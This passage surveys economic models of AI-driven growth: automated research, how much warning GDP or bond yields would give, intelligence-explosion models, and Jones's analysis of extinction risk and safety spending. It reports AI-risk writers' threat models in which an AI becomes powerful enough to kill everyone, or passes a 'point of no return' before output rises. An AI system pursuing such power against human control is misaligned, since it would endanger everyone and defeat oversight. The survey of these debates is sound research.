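If machines do only research, people still make the goods, so they keep a substantial share of income and their wages rise with technology. Given the economy-wide estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, long-run growth would be only slightly faster than without automated research and would still depend on population growth.

The transition could be much faster. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of Nvidia chips in use had been doubling every ten months. If that continued for five years, the chips could run 640 million virtual researchers with the same software. Spending on information equipment is less than 2% of US GDP, so research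 could expand a great deal before a shortage of workers to build chips slowed it down. Faster research could also lead to machines that automate production, after which growth would no longer depend on population.

Part of the measured difficulty of finding ideas may come from a decline in researchers' average ability as a larger share of the population entered research. Companies could avoid this decline by running many copies of their best AI system. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu corrected for the decline among human researchers and found that ideas get harder to find more slowly than the usual estimate implies. If λ is one, their result corresponds to a φ of about −0.7 instead of −2.1. A φ of −0.7 is almost exactly the threshold given earlier for an explosion in a Cobb-Douglas economy with a capital share of 40%. The real threshold is probably higher, since most evidence puts σ below one.

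Machines might also work together better than people do. Adding human researchers means adding separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas a company can enlarge a single AI system. According to a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, research on AI software has so far produced improvements quickly enough that progress could become self-reinforcing. The computing power needed to reach a given capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than efficiency has improved.

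Other constraints could keep research from accelerating. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so a project with ten such experiments of a month each takes ten months however many researchers work on it. The economy-wide data cannot show how important this is, because they reveal only the ratio between the returns to extra researchers and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Research may also require information that people and firms generate by doing ordinary work. The supply of that information grows with the economy, so billions of virtual researchers might still have to wait for it.

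### From the 2020 guide to the 2025 revision

The first version, from October 2020, was partly a textbook. Trammell and Korinek wrote it to introduce economists to the singularity debate and people in that debate to economics. It had no section on economies in which machines do both production and research. A longer text dated February 2023, which still has October 2020 on its cover, adds one and proves the condition for explosive growth in a Cobb-Douglas economy. It also extends the earlier result about automating both sectors, showing that a σ above one in production and of at least one in research is enough for a Type II explosion, unless natural resources limit growth.

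In the October 2023 National Bureau of Economic Research version, Trammell and Korinek moved the explanation of σ to an appendix and opened with Kaldor's facts and recent AI systems such as GPT-4. They also compared two centuries of steady US growth with five centuries of accelerating world growth to show that growth rates need not stay constant. In the abstract, they wrote that AI could let capital "self-replicate" by automating production and "self-improve" by automating research, and that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both.

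The September 2025 revision is about half as long and separates the two effects. Trammell and Korinek now call it a robust result that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower the labor share, but are less sure about the effects of automating research alone. They also moved the uncertainty about wages into the abstract. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the survey in 2026.

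In 2025, Trammell and Korinek reached their conclusion about research by combining the condition for automated research to cause an explosion with the estimate of −2.1 for φ, which fails that condition. Both were already in the February 2023 text. The two economists also concentrated on AI that can do essentially all work, which they thought might be close, and dropped many of the cases in which AI changes the economy only moderately. In that setting, fully automating production has nearly the same effect on growth across models, but the effect of automating research still depends on disputed measurements.

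The new version also replaced the labels for growth explosions. "Double-exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, is a Type I explosion, and "hyperbolic" growth is Type II. The main text gives the condition for strong research feedback as λ > β, where β is 1 − φ, but a footnote to the summary table misprints it as λ/(λ−β) > 1.

### What the survey leaves open

Trammell and Korinek assign no probabilities to these outcomes. Economists often choose assumptions to explore a mechanism, not because they think them realistic, so the number of models that predict an explosion is not evidence of how likely one is. In 2023 Trammell and Korinek referred readers who wanted a forecast to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave about a 50% chance that growth would rise at least tenfold if developers built human-level AI this century.

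Most of the wage results describe an average worker in an economy where everyone has a job. If pay fell very low, many people would stop working or fail to find work, so a falling wage in a model could show up as unemployment in reality. Averages also don't show who gains. So far, AI has narrowed productivity differences between people in some kinds of work, including customer service and writing, and widened them in others, such as debating and running small businesses in developing countries.

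The largest omission is the transition. A labor share that "vanishes" could take ten years or two hundred to disappear, and a wage that eventually rises could first fall for decades. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the first few years of this transition, from 2026 to 2030, with AI taking over a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers having to search for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point.

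## How sudden, and with what warning?

Many arguments about the dangers of AI depend on how much time people would have to react. If growth climbs for decades before it becomes extreme, governments can see it coming and change course, but statistics that appear months later are little help if machines become far more capable within a year. Nordhaus expected the gradual case, in which the economy would "flash sufficient warning signals" before a singularity.

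### The warning in Nordhaus's simulation

His own model does imply a long warning. The table follows the earlier example economy, in which σ is 1.25, capital improves 10% a year and the capital share starts at one third.

| Event | Year | Years left before growth passes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share has risen 5 percentage points | 9 | 43 |
| Capital share has risen 10 points | 16 | 36 |
| Growth has doubled, from 3.9% to 7.8% | 24 | 28 |
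| Growth passes 20% | 52 | 0 |

With σ at 1.1, the capital share takes nearly two decades to rise five percentage points, and growth doesn't pass 20% until more than 75 years after that.

A rising capital share is easy to misread as an early signal. The US capital share rose almost as fast after 2000 as it does at the start of this simulation, probably for reasons that had little to do with computers. But growth in the simulation also rises from 3.9% to 5% in the first nine years, and US growth showed no similar increase. A rising capital share together with accelerating growth would be a much better signal than either alone, and would still give about four decades of warning.

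The warning is long because the simulation holds σ and the pace of improvement constant. The simulation therefore does not show how much warning there would be before an AI system that could suddenly do most jobs.

### Weak links and the last few tasks

Weak links are a more general reason to expect gradual change. In Jones and Tonetti's main forecast, weak links hold growth to 2.5% a year as late as 2075, so people would have decades to adapt as machines took over one task after another.

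The argument is stronger for the beginning of the process than for the end. Take the earlier formula for the gain when machines supply unlimited quantities of some tasks. With σ at one half, output is proportional to 1/(1−s), where s is the share of income those tasks earned at the start. If s rises by one percentage point a year, growth from this source is one point divided by the share that remains:

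| Share of original income still in human tasks | Growth from automation | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | 50 |
| 20% | 5% | 80 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 |
| 5% | 20% | 95 |

Growth takes eighty years to reach 5% but only fifteen more to reach 20%. An observer during the first eighty years could reasonably conclude that automation was slow. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth from automation never accelerates. The two paths look similar for a long time, so a gradual start is weak evidence that later growth will also be gradual.

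### Intelligence can explode before output does

Weak links can also hide a danger. In Aghion and colleagues' example of self-improving AI, machine intelligence explodes, but output barely responds as long as production depends on physical tasks. This bottleneck reassures people about the pace of economic change, but it also makes GDP a poor measure of how capable machines have become.

How poor the warning is depends on how much paid work the machine does. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the machine's intelligence initially improves 10% a year and becomes infinite after ten years. After nine years it is ten times its starting level. The next table keeps σ at one half and assumes no improvement in physical work.

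| Share of income earned by the tasks AI does | Extra growth in year 0 | Extra growth in year 9 | Total gain in output by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 9.1% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the change would be obvious, although growth from this source never reaches Nordhaus's threshold. In the top row, the gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. An AI company that used its best system mainly for its own research would be close to the top row, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy.

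Output could catch up later if the machines found better ways to do physical work, but Aghion and colleagues pointed out that physical productivity might have a fixed maximum. In that case, unlimited intelligence would never produce unlimited output, and GDP would permanently understate the machines' abilities.

None of these equations models harm. They imply a hidden danger only if we also assume that a machine could do great damage through intelligence alone, for example by hacking or persuasion, before it had transformed factories and farms. If it first needed its own factories and power stations, people could see it building up the physical economy.

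### What AI risk writers expected

Writers on AI risk had been arguing about GDP since at least 2018, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it to define a slow "takeoff", their word for the transition to very powerful AI. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano thought this was more likely than a fast takeoff. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's threshold. Nordhaus's mechanism easily meets this definition of a slow takeoff. In the economy tabulated above, output first completes a four-year doubling around year 50 and a one-year doubling around year 76.

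Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with Christiano in a published exchange in 2021. He expected the economy to grow at ordinary rates until an AI system became powerful enough to kill everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand. He thought regulation would keep AI out of large sectors such as housing and medicine, and that a machine that could improve itself might quickly go from modestly useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Aghion and colleagues had cited a 2013 paper of his as a mathematical treatment of a Type II explosion, but the explosion he feared was in intelligence, as in their self-improvement example.

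The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) that people who want to reduce AI risk should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. That point could come before growth accelerates, so they can't tell how long they have from a forecast of when GDP will take off. He also thought GDP growth was a poor proxy for other important features of a takeoff, such as whether smaller accidents would give warning and how many groups would have comparable AI.

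The growth models are compatible with Yudkowsky's and Kokotajlo's positions but do not directly support them. The models show that output can lag behind intelligence, but they give no reason to think that a point of no return would fall within that lag. Whether it would depends on what an AI system could do to the people still running the physical economy.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy drew on the same models and judged it plausible that, within the century, AI would bring "explosive growth", which he defined as at least 30% a year.

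*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its forecast on the growth of research effort instead of GDP. Human research effort grows less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two are of similar size, the paper argues, total research effort will grow at roughly AI's rate, and a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. If income per person kept pace, fitting a century of 2% annual growth into ten years would mean growth of about 22% a year. Income might grow more slowly than that, because the paper predicts the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower progress where experiments are expensive.

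The paper's main concern is that people would not think any faster. It compares this to a century of ordinary change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical speed, President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. On this view, five years' warning may be worth only six months, because problems arrive ten times as fast while institutions work no faster than before.

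### What interest rates could reveal

GDP records what has already happened, whereas bond prices reflect what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that an AI transformation would therefore show up in long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) before it happened. Their argument starts from a standard rule:

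real interest rate = impatience + m × growth of consumption.

Here m measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Someone who expects to be rich soon has little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. With impatience at 1% and m at 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

A risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because nobody would be alive to use their savings. The risk adds to impatience, so a 10% chance of extinction each year would raise the rate by roughly ten percentage points. For someone worried about AI, the argument's main appeal is that rates should rise whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe. How suddenly the change comes doesn't matter, as long as investors foresee it and it comes before the bond matures.

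In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that the US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates. However, an investor who expects extinction can profit only if other investors come to share that view while there is still time to spend the winnings.

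Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries, they also found that real interest rates are higher when forecasters expect faster growth. The evidence on extinction is necessarily indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

Interest rates can be low even when investors see some chance of a jump in growth. Suppose the jump would be from 2% to 30%, twenty years from now. The rule, extended to allow for uncertainty, gives the following rates on a 30-year bond.

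| Probability of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The rate responds weakly to small probabilities because people value the bond mainly for the case in which the jump does not happen. If it does happen, they will be about sixteen times richer when the bond pays out and will hardly need the money. A chance of extinction has nearly the same effect: a 10% chance over the thirty years adds about a third of a percentage point. Even with ordinary growth, the simple rule predicts a higher rate than the actual one in 2022, so other influences, such as an aging population, must have been holding rates down, and a third of a point would be hard to detect among them. The rates of 2022 are good evidence that investors did not confidently expect an explosion, but they are compatible with a one-in-ten chance of one.

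The main objection concerns m and comes from *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker 2025), which points out that growth consists partly of better and entirely new products. If AI creates products that people value highly, an extra dollar may be worth at least as much in a richer future as it is today, and people would want to save for that future. If new products lowered m from 1 to 0.1, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of only 4%. Chow and colleagues accept that rates would not respond to a boom if new goods kept the value of extra spending high, and that greater uncertainty could push rates down. Even if Decker is right, rates should rise if investors came to expect extinction, because the objection does not apply to that case.

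Since then, markets have moved in the opposite direction to the one the simple rule predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

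If the standard model is right, the average release led investors to lower their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either effect would be an odd response to good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect more growth. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of them, or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

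*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors evidently respond to news about AI, but until economists agree on whether good news should raise or lower yields, a movement in either direction is a poor warning sign. This also weakens the Stanford tracker's reading of higher real interest rates as mild evidence of transformation.

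### Explosions inside AI research

If neither GDP nor bond yields give reliable warning, the remaining place to look is AI research itself. Economists and AI researchers have begun to apply the growth models' equations directly to that research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI asked whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. He found that this requires gains in both efficiency and capability.

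If AI systems become more efficient but can't do any new research tasks, people remain the bottleneck on the other tasks, as in the models of the whole economy. If AI systems learn new tasks but don't become more efficient, the number of chips limits progress instead. A company whose chips can run 1,000 virtual researchers still has only 1,000 when AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing nine tenths, so it has to spread them more thinly. In the wider economy, people could build more machines, but the stock of chips hardly grows over the short period that Tadepalli considers.

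Each kind of improvement has a return, and both returns must exceed one:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1−σ) × growth of research effort].

Dividing by research effort allows for ideas getting harder to find. If doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, the extra virtual researchers can do more than enough research to produce the next doubling. The lower of the two returns determines the long-run outcome. At a return of 2, the growth rate of AI technology doubles each time cumulative research doubles. At 1.07 it rises only about 5%, and at 0.5 it falls by nearly 30%, so progress fades.

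Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return at 1.07. The efficiency of AI systems on a fixed set of tasks had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than staff numbers at leading AI companies. For the capability return, he used measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. That time had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that people still had to do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he estimated the capability return at 3.45.

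Both estimated returns are above one, but the ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. Efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the draws, which is a firmer result. A model by Cunningham and Shetty, also from 2026, treats AI labor as abundant and so leaves out what may be the tighter limit. Tadepalli's own model omits the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could stop an explosion even if both conditions held.

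In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) criticized the usual self-improvement equation, in which progress depends on intelligence raised to some power. With that equation, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Slightly different equations give growth that accelerates forever without reaching infinity. Ord calls this class neglected in work on AI, but it corresponds to what the growth economists had already named a Type I explosion.

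In Ord's analysis, the two classes differ in how long each AI system takes to produce its successor. If every generation takes six months, only twenty generations fit into ten years, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into a single year. But training and testing a system must take some minimum time. If that minimum were one month, the halving would end at the fourth generation, and new systems would then arrive monthly. Ord therefore considers growth toward infinity somewhat less likely than recent models suggest.

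A new and much more capable system every month would still leave people very little time. Ord notes that bigger jumps between systems would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones, the kind of warning Kokotajlo cared about. He also points out that many recent models describe an explosion in efficiency (more AI labor of the same quality) rather than in intelligence. A company could direct research at intelligence as well, so these models may set a lower limit on how fast AI could improve.

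Better measurements could narrow these possibilities. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate, however, differ by a factor of ten. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, and each publishes different statistics on how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic, for example, has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals.

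## Inequality, loss of control and catastrophe in the growth economists' work

The growth models of an AI-driven singularity from 2015 to 2021 contain no wars, governments or disasters. Nordhaus discussed these subjects at some length in the last pages of his paper, but without equations. From about 2020, other growth theorists included the risk of human extinction in their equations and asked how much of that risk faster growth could justify.

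### Weapons, hostile users and hostile machines

Nordhaus thought that armed forces have strong reasons to automate, because the side with better technology tends to take everything and governments dislike risking soldiers' lives. He was most concerned about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. One of his examples was a South Korean sentry robot with a machine gun, built for the border with North Korea. Although information technology had not yet replaced much human labor in war, he thought it had probably saved lives, since battle deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan were far lower than in Korea and Vietnam.

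He expected rivals to copy any superintelligent system eventually, as they had copied machine guns and nuclear weapons, and he counted the machines themselves as possible adversaries. Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being did not reassure him, because a single unethical designer could leave it out, and an arms race would probably follow. He remarked that at least one human occupation would survive, protecting people from machines, and that defense might come to take much more than 5% of output.

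In the 2015 version, Nordhaus discussed hostile users under the heading "evil agents" and considered machines with their own ethics. By 2017 he had changed the heading and dropped the passage on ethics. In the introduction to the 2021 journal article, he listed catastrophic climate change among the things that could slow growth but mentioned no danger from AI.

These worries do not affect his forecasts. His equations include no mechanism for destroying capital or killing workers. An arms race could enter them only as a lower saving rate, which would delay the acceleration.

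### From income shares to power

Nordhaus expected that even after the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", when nearly all income goes to capital, that income would still reach people as long as they, or institutions such as governments, own the companies that own the machines. He thought who received it would depend on politics, taxes and inheritance. The possible recipients he listed included innovators, wealthy people who subvert institutions, the last workers whom machines cannot replace ("perhaps as gardeners or butlers") and whoever controls the intelligent machines "before they take over".

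Some arithmetic separates the economics from the politics. Suppose everyone earns the same wage, and compare the share of all income that goes to the richest tenth of the population:

| Capital's share of income | They own 10% of capital | They own 70% | They own 70%, and a 30% tax on capital income pays everyone an equal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| 99% | 10% | 69% | 52% |

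A growth model can predict which row an economy will end up in but not which column, because the column depends on ownership and law, which the models don't cover.

Redistribution would also get cheaper. If output rose tenfold while wages disappeared, a transfer worth 6% of output would replace all the labor income of an economy in which workers now earn 60%. Jones made the same general point in slides for a February 2026 talk, saying that if AI changes everything, there will be an enormous amount to redistribute, though the transition may be hard. That share is small enough that the main question is whether the owners of capital would have to agree to the transfer.

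That depends partly on whether they still need workers. The labor share is a poor guide to this, because workers who earn a tiny share of income can have almost no bargaining power or a great deal. In the constant-elasticity economy with σ = 2 and 10,000 machines per worker, workers earn 1% of income, and output would fall by only 2% if they all went on strike. In the Aghion–Jones–Jones economy with very fast automation, the labor share also approaches zero, but people still do a few essential tasks, so a strike would stop production altogether.

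Concluding from this that political power would become concentrated requires further premises, such as that governments treat people well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nordhaus discussed autonomous weapons, which could reduce the need for soldiers, but did not connect them to his discussion of labor. Trammell and Korinek mention the geopolitical balance of power among the things AI could transform, but limit their survey to economic effects.

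Inequality among workers could rise or fall, depending on whom computers replace. If they replace unskilled workers perfectly, Nordhaus reasoned, the unskilled wage falls at the same rate as the price of computing, and a 10% yearly decline halves it in under seven years. He compared such workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for adding columns of figures quickly until machines made the skill worthless. Skilled workers' pay would accelerate. If computers instead replace doctors and professors, they have to take unskilled jobs, and workers become much more equal.

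### Poorer countries

Aghion and colleagues conjectured that AI might make poorer countries fall further behind. In Zeira's model, this could happen because high-wage countries automate more. If technology improves 1% a year everywhere, and machines do 60% of tasks in a rich country and 35% in a poor one, output per worker grows 2.5% a year in the rich country and 1.5% in the poor one. After fifty years, the ratio of the rich country's income to the poor country's is 60% larger.

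The gap would stop widening for this reason once machines became cheap enough to replace low-paid workers too. But the poor country would have lost the advantage of low wages, and if foreigners owned the machines, much of the income would go abroad, where its government could not easily tax it. The conjecture is plausible, but it depends on how quickly machines get cheaper and who owns them. The chapter's main model also has only one country.

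### Jones's dilemma

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, included extinction in a growth model. He thought the kind of AI most likely to raise living standards enormously was also the kind most likely to pose an existential risk, so he asked when developing it would be worth the risk. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI system. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. To weigh the gain against the risk, Jones needed a value for life. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with forty years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

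One more year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and a loss worth 1% × 6, or 6%. The gamble pays, and society should continue until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk,

which here is 10. Life gets more valuable relative to goods as people get richer, so at some point they should stop. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society should never start.

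How soon to stop depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Jones calls this γ, and it is the same quantity as m in the interest-rate rule of the previous section. With consumption (c) measured relative to today's and death valued at zero, a person's well-being in a year is

6 + log c if γ is 1, and 7 − 1/c if γ is 2.

In the first case, well-being rises without limit, though slowly. In the second, it is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7. The results at a yearly risk of 1% differ enormously:

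| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, the model also gives a strange result when AI gets safer. If the yearly risk falls to 0.5%, the optimal period of use is 140 years, with a total risk of 50%, because society uses the extra safety to pursue more growth. With γ at 2, the optimal period is 11 years and the total risk is about 5%.

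Rich and poor people would also disagree about the gamble. At a yearly risk of 2% and with γ at 2, someone with average American consumption should refuse it. It looks attractive to someone who consumes half as much, because a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to them. Most of the world's people consume even less, and the model provides no way to decide whose preference should count.

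### Infinite consumption and longer lives

Jones's other model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts AI, with some chance that everyone dies at once, or continues to grow 2% a year. The model gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, and mortality halves | Immediate singularity | Immediate singularity, and mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
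| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The singularity here means infinite consumption, starting today. With γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking to get it, a result Jones found unappealing. With γ at 2, infinite consumption raises well-being only from 6 to 7. That would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven if the economy would otherwise stand still. Since ordinary growth would provide much of the benefit anyway, the cut-off drops to one in fourteen. Moving from fast growth to infinite output raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, which is awkward for the singularity literature because the difference between the two took so much mathematics to establish.

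Longer life is worth far more. Jones assumed that successful AI might cut yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This gain does not shrink as people get richer, because it is measured in the same units as the risk of extinction. Even without an increase in consumption, it would justify a 25% risk of extinction. The editor of the journal that published Jones's 2026 essay suggested at Conversable Economist that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

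Caring more about the future can raise or lower the extinction risk people would accept. When Jones nearly eliminated discounting, the cut-off for a singularity with γ at 3 fell from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI left mortality unchanged, because extinction would destroy more that people value. If AI halved mortality, the cut-off rose above 90%. The model's birth rate is constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the value of the additional people outweighs almost any risk. Jones showed that a weaker version of this result holds without lasting population growth. Doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive, and a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk to achieve that.

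These figures depend on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledged that many people would consider the extinction risk worse, and that the cut-offs should be lower if it is.

He also left out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden explored this in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. Houlden later found an error in his calculation of the best pause, and under the corrected calculation, pausing is the best choice in some cases where it originally was not.

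Jones's own numbers show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring a singularity without lengthening lives, and the risk is 5% today. That is below the cut-off of 7.1%, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. Waiting ten years is better still if the risk falls below about 3.2% in the meantime. If AI would also halve mortality, a ten-year wait isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk, because too many people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on AI's medical benefits, which nobody has yet measured.

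### What to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at least that high. A 0.3% risk is below every cut-off in the table above, so it would be worth taking under the dilemma model, but by the standard of the pandemic it would also justify a large effort at prevention.

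A calculation based on the value of life leads to a similar conclusion. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid the risk. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even if future generations were given no weight.

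Spending 1% of GDP a year on safety research for twenty years costs a little under $20,000 per person. At the same value of life, this is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, or a fifth of a 1% risk. Nobody knows whether safety research can achieve that, which is the weak point in the case for spending. According to the newspaper DT Next, Jones at first considered the question too open-ended for standard economics, and he included assumptions about effectiveness in his calculations.

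In the February talk he settled on a smaller figure, a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year. That spending would pay for itself if it removed about a fifteenth of a 1% risk. He argued that AI companies racing one another do not bear the full cost of the danger they create, and asked whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to subsidize safety work.

Shulman and Thornley reached a similar view about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention. They thought arguments based on the vast number of future people go too far for a democratic government, because they would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

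### Could faster growth make people safer?

Jones's dilemma treats an economy without AI as free of existential risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner had assumed otherwise in a 2020 working paper, in which risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on safety. He suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to be willing to pay for protection. In that case, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival, and stagnation could be disastrous. He also allowed that catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable if risk increases strongly with the size of the economy and research runs quickly into diminishing returns.

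Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguished two reasons why faster growth might reduce the risk of catastrophe. The simpler is that a faster economy spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5% until technology has improved fourfold, and zero afterwards. At 2% growth, the dangerous period lasts 69 years and the total risk is 29%. At 4%, it lasts 35 years and the total risk is 16%. If growth stops during this period, catastrophe is eventually almost certain.

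The other reason is that richer societies should give up more for safety, because a year of life becomes more valuable as consumption grows. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, doubling consumption raises that value from 6 years of today's average consumption per person to 26. Risk should therefore first rise with development and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after a similar one Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality. In a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less cumulative risk.

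This does not settle Jones's dilemma, because the 2024 paper's result concerns an acceleration of all technology together. In the example above, the total risk would stay at 29% if doubling the speed of progress also doubled the yearly risk, and would rise to 41% if it tripled the yearly risk. A race that speeds up AI faster than the means of controlling it could easily increase the yearly risk by more than it increases the speed of progress.

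The wealth argument also assumes that someone decides on safety for society as a whole. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Nordhaus expected an arms race among superintelligent powers, which would likewise give rivals a reason to neglect safety even if growth had made it affordable.

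### Weak links as targets

Weak links delay the economic gains from AI, but Jones argued in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may also bring the harms sooner, because an attacker has to damage only one link in the chain. In his examples, a malicious user hacks the financial system or a virology laboratory using an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering but needs no skill at construction or nursing.

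The task formula makes the asymmetry exact. Take ten equally important tasks and leave workers and machines where they are:

| σ between tasks | Output if one task improves tenfold | Output if one task shrinks by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +26% | −21% |
| 0.5 | +10% | −47% |
| 0.3 | +5% | −74% |

When σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the damage is about sixteen times as large as the benefit. An economist who argues from strong bottlenecks that AI will change little for decades must therefore also accept that the economy is easy to wreck.

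The table exaggerates lasting damage, since people would move workers and equipment into the broken task and find ways around it. It also gives no probability that an attack would succeed, and defenders could use the same AI systems to repair software before anyone exploited it. But for serious harm to come before fast growth, as Jones describes, attackers need to succeed only occasionally.

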